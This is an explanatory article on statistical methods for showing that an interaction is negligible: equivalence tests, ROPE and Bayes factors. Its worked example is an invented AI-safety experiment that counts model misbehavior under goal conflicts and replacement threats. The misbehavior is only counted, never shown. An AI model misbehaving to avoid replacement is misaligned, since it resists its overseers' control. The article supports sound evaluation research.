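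Price and Bonett conclude that their method is clearly better, while Zou and colleagues found that combined intervals were narrower and had about the right coverage on average. Which method does better seems to depend on the rates and sample sizes that each team simulated. Neither guarantees its stated coverage in every case. *Exact interval estimation for the linear combination of binomial proportions* (2024) describes intervals that do guarantee it, including one for interactions, but they require a long computer search over possible true rates. For a typical AI experiment, the adjusted interval is the practical choice because it takes one extra line of arithmetic and does not collapse to zero width.

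### When the same prompts appear in all four cells

The formulas above treat all the runs as independent. Researchers often write a set of prompts (the texts a model receives) and run each one in all four cells, adding the goal conflict and the threat as required. Some prompts provoke misbehavior more easily than others, whatever the condition, so the four results for a prompt tend to be alike. The right method is then to calculate a D for every prompt:

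d = (result with both) − (with conflict only) − (with threat only) + (with neither)

Each result is 1 for misbehavior and 0 otherwise, or a rate if the researcher runs the prompt several times per cell. The estimate is the average of these values, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts. TOST then proceeds as before. Schuirmann's studies had a similar design, in which every subject took both versions of the drug.

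Suppose the invented experiment used 500 prompts, each run once per cell, with the same totals of 10, 30, 25 and 50. One possibility is that d is +1 for 25 prompts, −1 for 20 and 0 for the other 455. The average is 5/500, or +1 point as before. The standard error is

SE = √[(45/500 − 0.01²)/500] = 0.0134, or 1.34 points

instead of 2.07. The 90% interval narrows to −1.2 to +3.2. TOST now succeeds easily at ±5 (p = 0.0015) and fails narrowly at ±3 (p = 0.07). The four totals alone would not have revealed this, so a study with repeated prompts has to publish its results prompt by prompt. Running each prompt more often makes each d more precise, but it does not replace having more prompts, because the prompts are the independent observations.

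Paired data can also produce an interval of zero width, because the standard deviation is zero if d is 0 for every prompt. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, found that existing intervals for the simpler case of two paired rates had poor coverage and could include impossible values. A researcher who prefers the bootstrap should resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt's four results together.

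### A dedicated test for negligible interaction

Cheng and Shao designed their test for medical trials that run in several hospitals. Before pooling the hospitals' data, analysts want to know that the treatment's effect does not vary much between hospitals, meaning that treatment and hospital interact little. The test measures the interaction relative to the random variation within cells and compares it with a margin in the same units. The analyst calculates the usual F statistic, which is large when the interaction is large, and declares the interaction negligible if F is below the value it would exceed 95% of the time if the true interaction were exactly at the margin.

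Cribbie, Ragoonanan and Counsell (2016), in *Testing for negligible interaction*, proposed an alternative for psychologists. In a 2×2 design, it is TOST with a bootstrap interval and a margin in the original units, which are percentage points for misbehavior rates. A margin in standard deviations would be awkward here, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no result depends on its rate. It is 14 points at a rate of 2% and 30 points at 10%, so the same standardized margin would allow an interaction about twice as large at the higher rate.

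To compare the tests, Cribbie and colleagues simulated experiments in which the true interaction was exactly at the margin, so a test that works as intended would wrongly call it negligible 5% of the time. They used 2×2 and 4×2 designs with an average of 40 observations per cell. The scores followed either a normal or a skewed distribution, and cell sizes and standard deviations were equal or unequal. They simulated 5,000 experiments for each combination and accepted error rates between 4% and 6%.

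In the 2×2 designs with normal scores, equal cell sizes and equal standard deviations, both tests had error rates near 5%. In other conditions, Cheng and Shao's test ranged from 2.0% to 12.6%, and it performed worst when scores were skewed and the largest cells also had the largest standard deviations. The bootstrap test stayed between 4.3% and 6.2%. The article calls all of these rates acceptable, although 6.2% is slightly above its limit. With 5,000 simulations, chance could easily explain the excess. Neither test was powerful at this sample size. When the true interaction was 5 points below a margin of about 20, the bootstrap test classified it as negligible in only 35% to 49% of experiments.

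This result matters for AI experiments because cells with different misbehavior rates have different standard deviations. Equal numbers of runs per cell give some protection. Cheng and Shao's test kept an accurate error rate in the 2×2 simulations with normal scores, equal cell sizes and unequal standard deviations. But researchers who sample more heavily from the conditions that provoke misbehavior, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, put most of their runs where the variation is greatest. This arrangement led to the most false claims of negligible interaction in the simulations. Cribbie and colleagues did not simulate yes-or-no results or repeated prompts, so their error rates do not carry over directly to rare misbehavior or paired results.

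Free software is available for the bootstrap test. The documentation of *neg.intcat* (Cribbie, 2024) gives a default of only 50 bootstrap samples, which leaves two or three beyond each end of a 90% interval. Researchers whose result is close to the margin should raise this to several thousand, because otherwise the verdict may change when they rerun the program.

### More than two levels

A researcher might test four kinds of goal conflict, each with and without a replacement threat. This 4×2 design contains six 2×2 contrasts, one for each pair of conflicts. An omnibus test, such as Cheng and Shao's, gives a single result for the whole design, so researchers can conclude that the interaction is negligible overall even when one of the contrasts is large.

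Cribbie and colleagues show this with a design of two rows and four columns. The true averages are 11, 0, 0 and 0 in the first row and 0, 0, 0 and 11 in the second, with a standard deviation of 10 in every cell. The contrast between the first and last columns is 11 − 0 − 0 + 11 = 22, more than two standard deviations. But the omnibus measure falls below the margin because it averages over all eight cells, four of which have no interaction. With 40 observations per cell, Cheng and Shao's test found the interaction negligible about 60% of the time. When applied to the individual contrasts, the same test did so only about 1% of the time.

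The bootstrap test cannot produce this contradiction, because the whole interaction counts as negligible only if every 2×2 contrast passes. This requirement lowers the test's power. When several contrasts are near the margin, they are unlikely to all pass, and in some of the 4×2 simulations the test detected a negligible interaction less than 10% of the time. The lower power is usually acceptable in safety work, since a single dangerous pairing of conflict and threat could be the most important result of the experiment. Cribbie and colleagues concede that an omnibus test may suit someone interested only in the overall pattern.

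If the overall test fails, a researcher may still want to report which contrasts are negligible. Testing several contrasts gives her several chances to be wrong, so she needs a correction. Cribbie and colleagues find that at most two-thirds of the contrasts can be close enough to the margin to add to the risk. Two-thirds of six is four, so with six contrasts she would divide 5% by four and test each contrast at 1.25%.

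### What the p-value does not say

A TOST p-value of 0.026 means that if D were exactly +5, an experiment of this size would give an estimate of +1 or lower 2.6% of the time. Like any p-value, it is not the chance that its null hypothesis is true. It also doesn't show that D is exactly zero. Tomek and colleagues point out that standard tests can never show this, only that a difference is too small to matter.

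The p-value also can't be interpreted without the margin. The same data give p = 0.026 with a margin of 5 and p = 0.17 with a margin of 3, so "equivalence, p = 0.026" is uninformative unless the margin and the interval appear beside it. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and the Responsible Use of Generative AI*, a study of Peruvian university students, is a good example of such reporting. It tested two non-significant interactions against bounds of ±0.10. One had a 90% interval from −0.063 to 0.023 and passed. The other had an interval from −0.010 to 0.102 and narrowly failed (p = 0.056), and the article claims only that it detected no significant interaction there.

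Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the data, because some margin will always pass. After seeing an interval of −2.4 to +4.4, anyone could choose ±5. With 100 runs per cell the interval would be −6.6 to +8.6, and ±9 would pass. It might be sound to say that D is within ±9, but not to call it negligible, because the margin would reflect the size of the experiment instead of what matters. Suppose an evaluator would have chosen ±3 but settles for ±5 once she sees the result. If the true D is +3, which she would have considered important, she would call it negligible in almost a quarter of experiments with 500 runs per cell.

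Schuirmann said that experts in medicine and pharmacology, not the statistician, should choose the margin. Both the Peruvian study and *Predictors and prevalence of support for white nationalism in the United States* based it on their own sensitivity instead. The white nationalism study used ±2.5 percentage points, roughly the smallest effect that one of its experiments could reliably detect. Its researchers did not register this margin in advance, but they state that they set it before running the equivalence tests. This is better than choosing it afterwards, though they could already have seen the estimates from their ordinary tests. A dated public record from before the first run would remove that doubt, but it would not show that an effect of 2.5 points is too small to matter.

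## How does a region of practical equivalence work?

Unlike TOST, a Bayesian analysis can give the probability that an interaction is negligible, but only if the researcher first states how plausible different interactions were before the experiment. The region of practical equivalence (ROPE) is the range of values of D that she treats as practically zero. Like the equivalence margin, it should be based on the smallest effect of interest.

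### Prior, posterior and highest density interval

The prior is a distribution of probability over the possible values of D before the data, and the posterior is the distribution after them. Kelter (2020), in *How to choose between different Bayesian posterior indices for hypothesis testing*, gives the rule that connects them:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The likelihood of a value of D is the probability of the observed data if that value were true. Values with a high likelihood gain probability, and the others lose it.

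A flat prior treats all values of D as equally plausible, so the posterior has the same shape as the likelihood. With 500 runs per cell, the posterior is very nearly a normal (bell-shaped) curve. In the invented experiment, it peaks at the estimate, +1 point, and its standard deviation is the standard error, 2.07 points.

The 95% highest density interval (HDI) contains 95% of the posterior probability, and every value inside it has a higher density than any value outside. For this curve, the HDI is 1 ± 1.96 × 2.07, or −3.1 to +5.1 points. The 95% confidence interval has the same limits, but the HDI can be interpreted more directly. Given the flat prior, there is a 95% probability that D is between −3.1 and +5.1.

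A different prior changes the answer. Suppose a researcher expects interactions to be small and uses a normal prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. Her HDI is −2.3 to +3.3, and the probability that D is within ±3 points is 95%, up from 81% under the flat prior. But she had already put that probability at 87% before the experiment, so much of her confidence did not come from the data. Kelter warns that extreme priors can distort estimates or push them in a desired direction.

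### Kruschke's rule

The psychologist John Kruschke introduced a decision rule for the HDI and the ROPE in 2011 and explained it further in *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation* (2018). For an interaction, it has three outcomes:

- If the whole 95% HDI is inside the ROPE, accept that the interaction is practically zero.
- If the whole HDI is outside the ROPE, reject this.
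- If the HDI is partly inside and partly outside, withhold judgment.

With a ROPE of ±5 points, the invented experiment is undecided, because the HDI extends to +5.1, just outside the ROPE. But the experiment passed TOST with the same margin.

The rule can accept practical equivalence even when the HDI excludes zero. In the larger version of the experiment, with 10,000 runs per cell, the best estimate of D is +1 and the HDI runs from +0.1 to +1.9. The rule still accepts equivalence for a ROPE of ±3 because the whole HDI lies inside it.

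### The probability inside the region

Instead of comparing two intervals, a researcher can report how much of the posterior is inside the ROPE. For the invented experiment, the normal curve gives these shares:

| ROPE | Probability that D is below it | Inside it | Above it | Kruschke's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 points | 7% | 61% | 31% | Undecided |
| ±3 points | 3% | 81% | 17% | Undecided |
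| ±4 points | 1% | 92% | 7% | Undecided |
| ±5 points | 0.2% | 97% | 3% | Undecided |
| ±6 points | under 0.1% | 99% | 1% | Accept |

Kruschke's rule labels both a 3% chance of an excess above 5 points and a 17% chance of an excess above 3 points "undecided", though an evaluator might accept the first risk and refuse the second. For a safety argument that needs only an upper limit, the relevant column is the probability above the ROPE.

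A medical trial shows the same loss of information. In *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024) reexamine a trial of programs to reduce cannabis use among 2,190 Australian students. The ROPE for the odds ratio between groups was 0.9 to 1.1. After 36 months the HDI was 0.12 to 0.99, which overlaps the ROPE, so the trial's researchers called the result ambiguous. Yet the odds ratio had only a 4% probability of being inside the ROPE and a 93% probability of being below 0.9.

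A researcher who wants a verdict from the probability still needs a cut-off. Under the rule in the manual of bayestestR, a package for the statistical language R, she accepts equivalence if more than 97.5% of the whole posterior is inside the ROPE and rejects it if less than 2.5% is. At ±5 the share is 97.2%, so this rule gives no verdict either. When the HDI is close to the edge of the ROPE, *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point (“Null”) Hypothesis*, an online textbook chapter, advises showing the share for a range of widths, as in the table. Readers can then apply their own margin, but the researcher should still state hers before the experiment.

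### Simulating the posterior from the counts

The normal curve is an approximation, and it fails when a cell has few or no cases of misbehavior. A short simulation avoids it. It uses the Beta distribution, which describes probabilities for a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a rate. If the prior for a cell's rate is flat and k of its n runs show misbehavior, the posterior for that rate is exactly Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). For the invented experiment, the four posteriors are:

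- Neither condition: Beta(11, 491)
- Goal conflict only: Beta(31, 471)
- Replacement threat only: Beta(26, 476)
- Both conditions: Beta(51, 451)

The computer draws one random rate from each distribution and calculates D from the four draws. After 100,000 repetitions, the list of D values approximates the posterior of D. The share of values between −3 and +3 estimates the probability that D is within ±3 points. This share is about 80%, compared with 81% from the normal curve, and the share within ±5 is about 97% by both methods. The computer can also use the same draws to approximate the posterior of any other measure, such as a ratio of odds, by calculating it from each set of four rates.

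This flat prior effectively adds two imaginary runs to each cell, one with misbehavior and one without. That hardly matters with 500 real runs, but it can matter a lot in a small cell with no misbehavior. If none of 20 runs shows misbehavior, the posterior mean is 1/22, or 4.5%, compared with 1/502, or 0.2%, if none of 500 does.

The imaginary runs almost cancel out in D when all four cells have the same number of runs, but not when the cells are unequal. Suppose the researcher had made only 20 runs with neither condition, had seen no misbehavior in them, and had kept the other three cells the same. The observed D would be 10 − 6 − 5 + 0 = −1 point, but the posterior mean would be +3.4 points, because the prior raises the baseline rate by 4.5 points and the other rates by less than 0.2 each. Adding half an imaginary run of each kind, as Price and Bonett do, would give +1.3 points. When two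 reasonable priors give such different results, the small cell needs more runs.

The flat prior is also not neutral about the interaction. If each of the four rates is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, then before any data are seen, the probability that D is within ±3 points is only 4%. Etz and colleagues also mention the statistician Ronald Fisher's objection that a prior can be flat on only one scale. A prior that is flat for rates is not flat for log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), which logistic regression uses.

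### When the scale changes the verdict

Etz and colleagues criticize Kruschke's rule because its result can depend on how the researcher expresses the same quantity. In their invented example, a hamster learns to smell whether cheese is safe and is right 32 times out of 47. Its owners count any success rate from 47% to 53% as guessing, so that range is the ROPE. The HDI for the success rate is 54% to 80%, which lies entirely outside the ROPE, so they reject guessing. When the same rates are expressed as odds, the ROPE is 0.89 to 1.13 and the HDI is 1.02 to 3.61. These ranges overlap, so the owners have to withhold judgment, even though the data and the prior are the same. In another of their examples, changing from rates to log-odds turns a rejection into no decision.

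This happens because density measures probability per unit of the scale. The steps from 1% to 2% and from 50% to 51% are both one percentage point wide, but in log-odds they are 0.70 and 0.04 wide. Converting to log-odds therefore spreads the probability near 1% much more thinly than the probability near 50%, so different values have the highest density.

When an interaction is measured as a ratio, its HDI can depend on whether the researcher computes it for the ratio or for the ratio's logarithm. In the invented experiment, the odds of misbehavior with both conditions are 0.68 times the odds predicted by multiplying the two conditions' odds ratios. From the same posterior, the HDI is 0.28 to 1.63 if she computes it for the logarithm and converts it back, and 0.21 to 1.44 if she computes it for the ratio itself. An evaluator who would tolerate any ratio below 1.5 would accept the second interval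 but not the first. The probability that the ratio is below 1.5 is 96% either way.

Etz and colleagues recommend reporting this probability, or replacing the HDI with an equal-tailed interval, which leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end. Both give the same answer on every scale, as long as the researcher converts the ROPE too. With an HDI, a change of scale can turn an acceptance or a rejection into "undecided", or the reverse, but it can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. For D in percentage points, the two kinds of interval are practically the same here because the posterior is almost symmetric.

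### Default regions are not safety margins

Statistical software supplies a default ROPE if the researcher does not set one. For logistic regression, the help page for bayestestR's *rope_range* gives −0.18 to +0.18 log-odds. The limit is based on half of 0.2 standard deviations, an effect that psychologists conventionally call "small". Multiplying this 0.1 by π/√3, the standard deviation of the logistic distribution, converts it to log-odds. The source code, *Find Default Equivalence (ROPE) Region Bounds*, applies the same range to every logistic model, whatever the baseline rate.

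A change of 0.18 log-odds multiplies or divides the odds by 1.2. What that permits depends heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline rate | Rates the default treats as equivalent | Largest increase it ignores, per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.083% to 0.12% | 2 more cases |
| 50% | 45.5% to 54.5% | 450 more cases |

The default may be stricter than necessary for rare, minor misbehavior and far too lenient for common, serious misbehavior. Interactions add another difficulty, because zero on the log-odds scale means that odds ratios multiply. In the invented experiment, multiplying them gives a combined rate of 14.1%, so under the default any rate from about 12.1% to 16.5% counts as no interaction. A rate of exactly 9%, the additive prediction, where D is zero, would therefore count as an interaction, but a rate 7.5 points higher would not.

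In *ROPE range specification for binary models*, a discussion on the forum of the statistical software Stan, one contributor suggests setting the region from the baseline odds and the largest odds one would consider equivalent. For example, an evaluator who can ignore an increase of 0.1 percentage points needs an upper limit of 0.69 log-odds if the baseline is 0.1%, but only 0.004 if it is 50%. If her margin is for D, she can skip this conversion and apply the margin directly to the simulated values of D.

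By default, bayestestR's *rope* function reports the share of the 95% interval inside the ROPE, not the share of the whole posterior. For the invented experiment and a ROPE of ±5, it would print about 99.8% instead of 97.2%. The default interval is now equal-tailed, although the manual's description of the option still names the HDI. A paper should therefore state the interval, the ROPE and the prior.

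### Estimating the interaction across scenarios

So far D has been a single number, but it may vary between scenarios. A hierarchical model estimates a D for each scenario together with their average and their spread. It assumes that the true values of D come from a common distribution, usually a normal curve with standard deviation τ. If every scenario has the same standard error SE, the estimate for one scenario is a weighted average:

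estimate = w × (D observed in this scenario) + (1 − w) × (average D over all scenarios)

w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

The model pulls each scenario's estimate toward the average. This is called shrinkage, and it is stronger when the scenario's own result is less precise or when the model treats the scenarios as more alike.

Suppose the invented runs came from ten scenarios, with 50 runs per cell in each, so the standard error for one scenario is about 6.5 points. Suppose also that the observed D is +10 in one scenario and zero in the other nine, so the average is still +1. If τ is 2 points, w is 0.09 and the model reduces the +10 to +1.8. The probability that this scenario's true D is within ±5 points is then 87%, compared with 21% based on its own runs alone. If τ is 10 points, the estimate is +7.3 and the probability is 33%.

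Shrinkage is often right, because if the true D were zero in all ten scenarios, the highest of ten estimates this noisy would average around +10 by chance alone. But if the interaction in that one scenario is real, shrinkage removes most of it from the estimate, and an evaluator who reads only the shrunken estimates will miss it. The researcher usually estimates τ from the data, but ten scenarios provide little information about it, so the prior on τ can determine the result.

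The scale matters here too, because hierarchical logistic regression shrinks interactions on the log-odds scale. In the invented experiment, a prior centered on zero on that scale pulls the combined rate toward 14.1%, which gives a D of +5.1 rather than zero.

A researcher who uses such a model should publish each scenario's unshrunken D beside the model's estimate and repeat the analysis with a wider prior for τ. If one scenario stands out, adding runs to it will help more than trying another prior. With 500 runs per cell in that scenario, w would rise from 0.09 to 0.48 even if τ were only 2 points.

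## When does a Bayes factor favor no interaction?

A ROPE analysis gives the probability that D is small, but it cannot give the probability that D is exactly zero. Its prior spreads probability smoothly over a range of values, which leaves none for any single value. A Bayes factor treats "no interaction" as a hypothesis in its own right and compares it with a stated alternative:

BF01 = (probability of the data if D is zero) / (probability of the data under the alternative)

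If BF01 is 5, the data are five times as probable under no interaction as under the alternative, and if it is 1/5, they are five times as probable under the alternative. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, follows the statistician Harold Jeffreys in treating anything between 1/3 and 3 as weak evidence. Labels for larger values vary. In the four sets Kelter compares, a factor between 3 and 10 is called anything from "weak to moderate" to "substantial".

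The alternative has to specify how large the interaction might be, because "there is an interaction" alone doesn't give the data a definite probability. A common choice is a normal distribution for D, centered on zero, with a standard deviation of s points, where s is called the prior scale. With s = 5, the alternative assigns a probability of about two-thirds to interactions within ±5 points, and 95% to those within about ±10.

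### Bayes factors and posterior odds

A Bayes factor is not the odds that there is no interaction. Those odds also depend on how plausible the two hypotheses were before the experiment:

posterior odds = BF01 × prior odds

With s = 5, the invented experiment gives a BF01 of 2.4. A researcher who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the probability of no interaction at about 70%. If she started at 20%, she should now be at about 37%, and if she started at 80%, at about 90%.

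Wong et al. (2022) surveyed 108 researchers about Bayes factors and found that some interpreted them as posterior odds. Wong et al. consider the two most worrying errors to be this one and forgetting that the evidence is relative. A Bayes factor supports a hypothesis only in comparison with a particular alternative, so the claim that it favors no interaction is incomplete until the researcher names that alternative. In the invented experiment, the estimate is +1, halfway between 0 and +2, so the Bayes factor for "exactly zero" against "exactly +2" is 1. Against "exactly +8", it is about 276.

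### The formula

With 500 runs per cell, the estimate D̂ follows a normal curve closely. If the true D is zero, D̂ varies around zero only by chance, with variance SE². Under the alternative, D itself varies around zero with variance s², and chance adds SE² to that, so D̂ has a variance of s² + SE². The probability density of the observed estimate is then

- under no interaction: exp(−D̂²/(2SE²)) / √(2π SE²)
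- under the alternative: exp(−D̂²/(2(s² + SE²))) / √(2π(s² + SE²))

Dividing the upper expression by the lower one, and writing z for D̂/SE, gives

BF01 = √(1 + s²/SE²) × exp(−½ z² s²/(s² + SE²))

The square root is always above 1, so it favors no interaction. It is larger when the alternative spreads more of its probability over estimates that did not occur. The exponential is never above 1, and it shrinks as the estimate moves away from zero. In the invented experiment, SE is 2.07 and z is 0.48, so with s = 5 the two factors are 2.62 and 0.90, and their product is 2.4.

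A researcher who thinks that the two conditions together can only produce extra misbehavior may prefer a half-normal alternative, which keeps only the half of the curve above zero. Its Bayes factor is the two-sided one divided by twice the posterior probability that D is positive. With s = 5 this probability is 67%, so BF01 is 2.4/(2 × 0.67), or 1.8. This is lower than the two-sided value because the estimate is positive, as this alternative predicts.

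| Prior scale s | BF01 against a normal alternative | BF01 against a half-normal alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 points | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 20 points | 8.7 | 6.3 |

Kelter describes another way to compute the same Bayes factor, the Savage-Dickey ratio, which divides the posterior density at D = 0 by the prior density there. With s = 5 these densities are 0.189 and 0.080 per point, so the ratio is again 2.4. This method is useful when a cell has too few cases of misbehavior for the normal curve to fit well, because a computer can estimate the posterior density from simulated draws.

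With the same four rates but only 100 runs per cell, the p-value rises, which could be mistaken for better support for no interaction. BF01 with s = 5 falls from 2.4 to 1.5, which correctly indicates weaker support.

The formula also limits how strongly an experiment can favor no interaction. The exponential is at most 1, when the estimate is exactly zero, so BF01 can never exceed the square-root factor. With 500 runs per cell and s = 5, that limit is about 2.6, so even perfectly additive rates would have been weak evidence by Jeffreys's convention. Dienes makes the same point with an invented study of mood and learning, in which two groups with identical average scores give a Bayes factor of only about 1.7 in favor of no effect.

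### Why a vague alternative favors the null

As s grows, the square root grows without limit while the exponential hardly changes. A researcher can therefore make BF01 as large as she likes, whatever the estimate, by increasing s to allow for larger interactions. This is part of the Jeffreys-Lindley problem.

The 20-point scale in the table shows how this happens. The separate effects predict a combined rate of 9%, so D cannot be below −9, because the combined rate would then be negative. Yet the normal alternative with s = 20 puts about a third of its probability there. It puts another sixth above +20, which would mean a combined rate of more than 29%. The Bayes factor favors no interaction by 8.7 to 1 largely because this alternative puts so much probability on values that were never credible. With s = 5, only about 4% of the probability is on impossible rates.

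The choice of scale can also change the conclusion in a large experiment. When the invented experiment has 10,000 runs per cell, the ordinary test finds a significant interaction (p = 0.03). BF01 is 0.5 with s = 2, which slightly favors an interaction; 1.1 with s = 5, which is nearly neutral; and 4.2 with s = 20, which favors no interaction and so contradicts the test.

*Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (2018) traces the disagreement to an extra factor of √n in the Bayesian test. When SE is much smaller than s, the square root in the formula is close to s/SE, which grows in proportion to √n as SE shrinks. For a result at exactly p = 0.05, BF01 with s = 5 is 0.5 at 500 runs per cell, 3.6 at 50,000 and 11 at 500,000. At 50,000 runs per cell, an estimate at p = 0.05 is only 0.4 points from zero, which is more likely if there is no interaction than under an alternative where 5 points is typical.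 How much this matters depends on whether that alternative was plausible.

A narrow prior therefore has opposite effects in the two Bayesian methods, as Hoyda, Counsell and Cribbie (2019) explain in *Traditional and bayesian approaches for testing mean equivalence*. In estimation it narrows the HDI and makes equivalence easier to show, but in a Bayes factor it makes the alternative resemble the null, so the data provide little evidence for one over the other. The normal prior with a standard deviation of 2 points made a negligible D look more probable in the ROPE analysis, but using that prior for the alternative gives a BF01 of only 1.3.

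### How to justify the prior scale

Dienes argues that the alternative hypothesis should represent what a theory predicts, and that other effects in the same experiment often limit how large the predicted effect can be. His example is a study by Buhle and colleagues that tested whether placebos and distraction relieve pain by the same mechanism. If they do, a placebo should help less when the patient is already distracted. At most, distraction could remove the placebo's whole effect of 0.4 units on the pain scale, so the interaction should be between 0 and 0.4. Dienes treats all values in that range as equally plausible. The observed interaction was 0.04 in the wrong direction, with a standard error of 0.12, and the Bayes factor favors no interaction by about 3.4 to 1.

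The same reasoning applies to one theory about the invented experiment. If a goal conflict and a replacement threat act through the same mechanism, the threat might add nothing once the conflict is present. The threat alone adds 3 points, so D should be between −3 and 0. Against this alternative, BF01 is 1.8.

Extra misbehavior has no such natural ceiling. One possible ceiling comes from assuming that risk ratios multiply, which predicts a combined rate of 15%, or a D of +6. If every value of D from 0 to +6 is equally plausible, BF01 is 1.5. This assumption also gives some support for a prior scale of about 5 points, but none for a scale of 20.

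Dienes forbids using the estimate of D itself to set the scale, because that would count the same result twice, but allows using other parts of the data. For an interaction, the separate effects share three of the four cells with D, so chance errors in those cells affect both. It is safer to take the separate effects from a pilot experiment.

The scale can also come from earlier studies of similar interactions. Suppose a comparable model had shown a D of +4. Dienes would usually advise a half-normal alternative with s = 4, which gives a BF01 of 1.5. If the researcher has reason to expect a value near +4 rather than a smaller one, Dienes suggests a normal curve centered there with a standard deviation of half that value, which gives a BF01 of 2.1. Published estimates of interactions may be too large, because significant results are more likely to be published, and a scale based on them would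 tilt the test toward no interaction. *How Do I Know What My Theory Predicts?* offers further rules of thumb, including one for the effects in factorial experiments.

Wherever the scale comes from, a paper should report the range of scales over which its verdict holds. For the invented experiment and a normal alternative, BF01 is between 1 and 3 for every scale up to 6.6 points and exceeds 10 only for scales above 23 points. Readers learn more from "undecided for any scale up to 6.6 points" than from a single Bayes factor. They can also see that strong support for no interaction would require an alternative that hardly anyone would defend.

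Sometimes the conclusion changes within the reasonable range. Dienes reexamines a comparison of two therapies for depression, in which the Bayes factor for equal effectiveness is 2.8 if only the established therapy could be better and 3.4 if either could. The strength of evidence is almost the same, but only the second value exceeds the conventional threshold of 3. When reasonable alternatives lead to different conclusions, he recommends collecting more data or, if that isn't possible, acknowledging that the result is ambiguous.

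### A puzzle about low rates

Software can supply a default prior, and for rare events that default may determine the result. In *A Puzzle of Proportions*, Dablander, Huth and colleagues (2021) compared two standard Bayesian tests of whether two groups have the same rate. The more popular one, the independent-beta test, by default gives each group's rate its own flat prior between 0% and 100%. The logit test puts normal priors on the average of the two groups' log-odds and on the difference between them.

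In one medical trial, 15 of 493 women lost a pregnancy under one approach to treating high blood pressure, compared with 13 of 488 under another. The independent-beta test gives a BF01 of 12.3, which many researchers would call strong evidence of no difference. The logit test gives 1.17, which is practically no evidence either way.

The gap is even wider if neither group has any events. Suppose there are 100 people in each group. Under a flat prior, the probability of no events among 100 people is 1/101. If the two rates are independent, the probability of none in either group is therefore 1/101². If the groups share one rate, they are in effect a single group of 200, and the probability is 1/201. The ratio is

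BF01 = 101²/201 = 50.75

The logit test gives 1.40 for the same data.

Dablander and colleagues explain the difference by what each test predicts when rates are close to zero. In the independent-beta test, a rate near 0% in one group leaves the other group's rate as uncertain as before, with an average of 50%. The alternative hypothesis therefore predicts a huge difference, so two low rates appear to be strong evidence for the null. The logit test measures differences in log-odds, and a difference of one default standard deviation, which is 1, raises a rate of 1% to only 2.7%. At low rates, its alternative hypothesis therefore predicts small differences, much as the null does, and the data cannot distinguish the two. At rates near 50% the two tests roughly agree, with Bayes factors of 5.7 and 3.7 for groups of 100.

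The tests can even support opposite conclusions. In a large aspirin trial, 26 of 11,034 people on a placebo and 10 of 11,037 on aspirin had fatal heart attacks. The independent-beta test favors no effect by about 20 to 1, while the logit test favors an effect by about 5 to 1. Across 39 null results from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the median BF01 was 12.3 with the independent-beta test and 4.8 with the logit test.

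Dablander and colleagues recommend the logit test. They also found that varying the settings of the independent-beta test would not have revealed the problem, because the test still favored the null. A researcher should also try a different kind of prior and compare the Bayes factor with the posterior estimates, which were very similar under both tests.

The same problem arises with interactions. The simulation in the ROPE analysis gave each of the four rates a flat prior. These priors had little effect on the posterior, but the Savage-Dickey ratio computed with them gives a BF01 of about 26, roughly what a prior scale of 60 points would give. A researcher could therefore report strong evidence of no interaction from counts that give a BF01 of only 2.4 with s = 5.

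For an additive claim, it is better to put the prior directly on D and choose a scale that suits the low rates. Switching to the logit scale does not solve the problem, because "no interaction" would then mean a D of +5.1 instead of zero. The normal approximation fails in cells with no misbehavior, so those cells need further care.

### Is an interaction ever exactly zero?

Hoyda and colleagues cite an objection from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued that exact null hypotheses never hold to arbitrary precision. The objection is stronger for interactions, because a D of exactly zero would require the model's behavior to be perfectly additive on the chosen scale, which is only one of several possible scales.

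This hardly matters in a small experiment, but a very large one will detect even a trivial departure from zero. With 100,000 runs per cell and the same four rates, the data would be over 400 million times more probable under the alternative with s = 5 than under no interaction. The estimate would still be 1 point, which is too small to matter to an evaluator who has chosen a margin of ±5.

To avoid this, Morey and Rouder (2011), in *Bayes factor approaches for testing interval null hypotheses*, developed tests in which the null covers a small range of negligible effects around zero. For an interaction, one version starts with a single normal prior for D and divides it at the margin. The null is "D is within ±5 points" and the alternative is "D is outside ±5 points". The Bayes factor is the posterior odds of being inside divided by the prior odds:

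BF = [P(inside | data)/P(outside | data)] / [P(inside)/P(outside)]

With s = 5, the probability of being inside is 68% before the data and 98.4% after them. The odds rise from 2.15 to about 61, so the Bayes factor is about 28. Other scales give very different values:

| Prior scale s | BF01 for exactly zero | Bayes factor for within ±5 against outside | Probability within ±5 before the data | Probability within ±5 after the data |
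|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.3 | 14 | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 5 points | 2.4 | 28 | 68% | 98.4% |
| 20 points | 8.7 | 145 | 20% | 97.3% |

The interval null has the same problem with vague alternatives, because its Bayes factor also grows with the scale. It rises from 14 to 145 even as the final probability that D is within ±5 falls slightly. This happens because the Bayes factor measures how much the data changed the odds. With s = 20, the researcher initially thought a negligible interaction was unlikely, so the data changed the odds more. An evaluator who has to decide whether D is negligible should look at the final probability, which is the share of the posterior inside the ROPE. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)* (2019) explains how the two methods are related.

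The Bayes factors of 2.4 and 28 are consistent because the first tests whether D is exactly zero and the second tests whether it is within ±5 points. A true D of +2 would belong to the alternative in the first test and to the null in the second. With s = 5, the alternative in the first test places about two-thirds of its prior probability within ±5 points, where it fits the data well. The interval test moves these small interactions to the null and leaves only larger ones in the alternative, which fit the data much worse. A Bayes factor of 28 is therefore strong evidence, given that prior, that D is within ±5, but not that the two effects are exactly additive.

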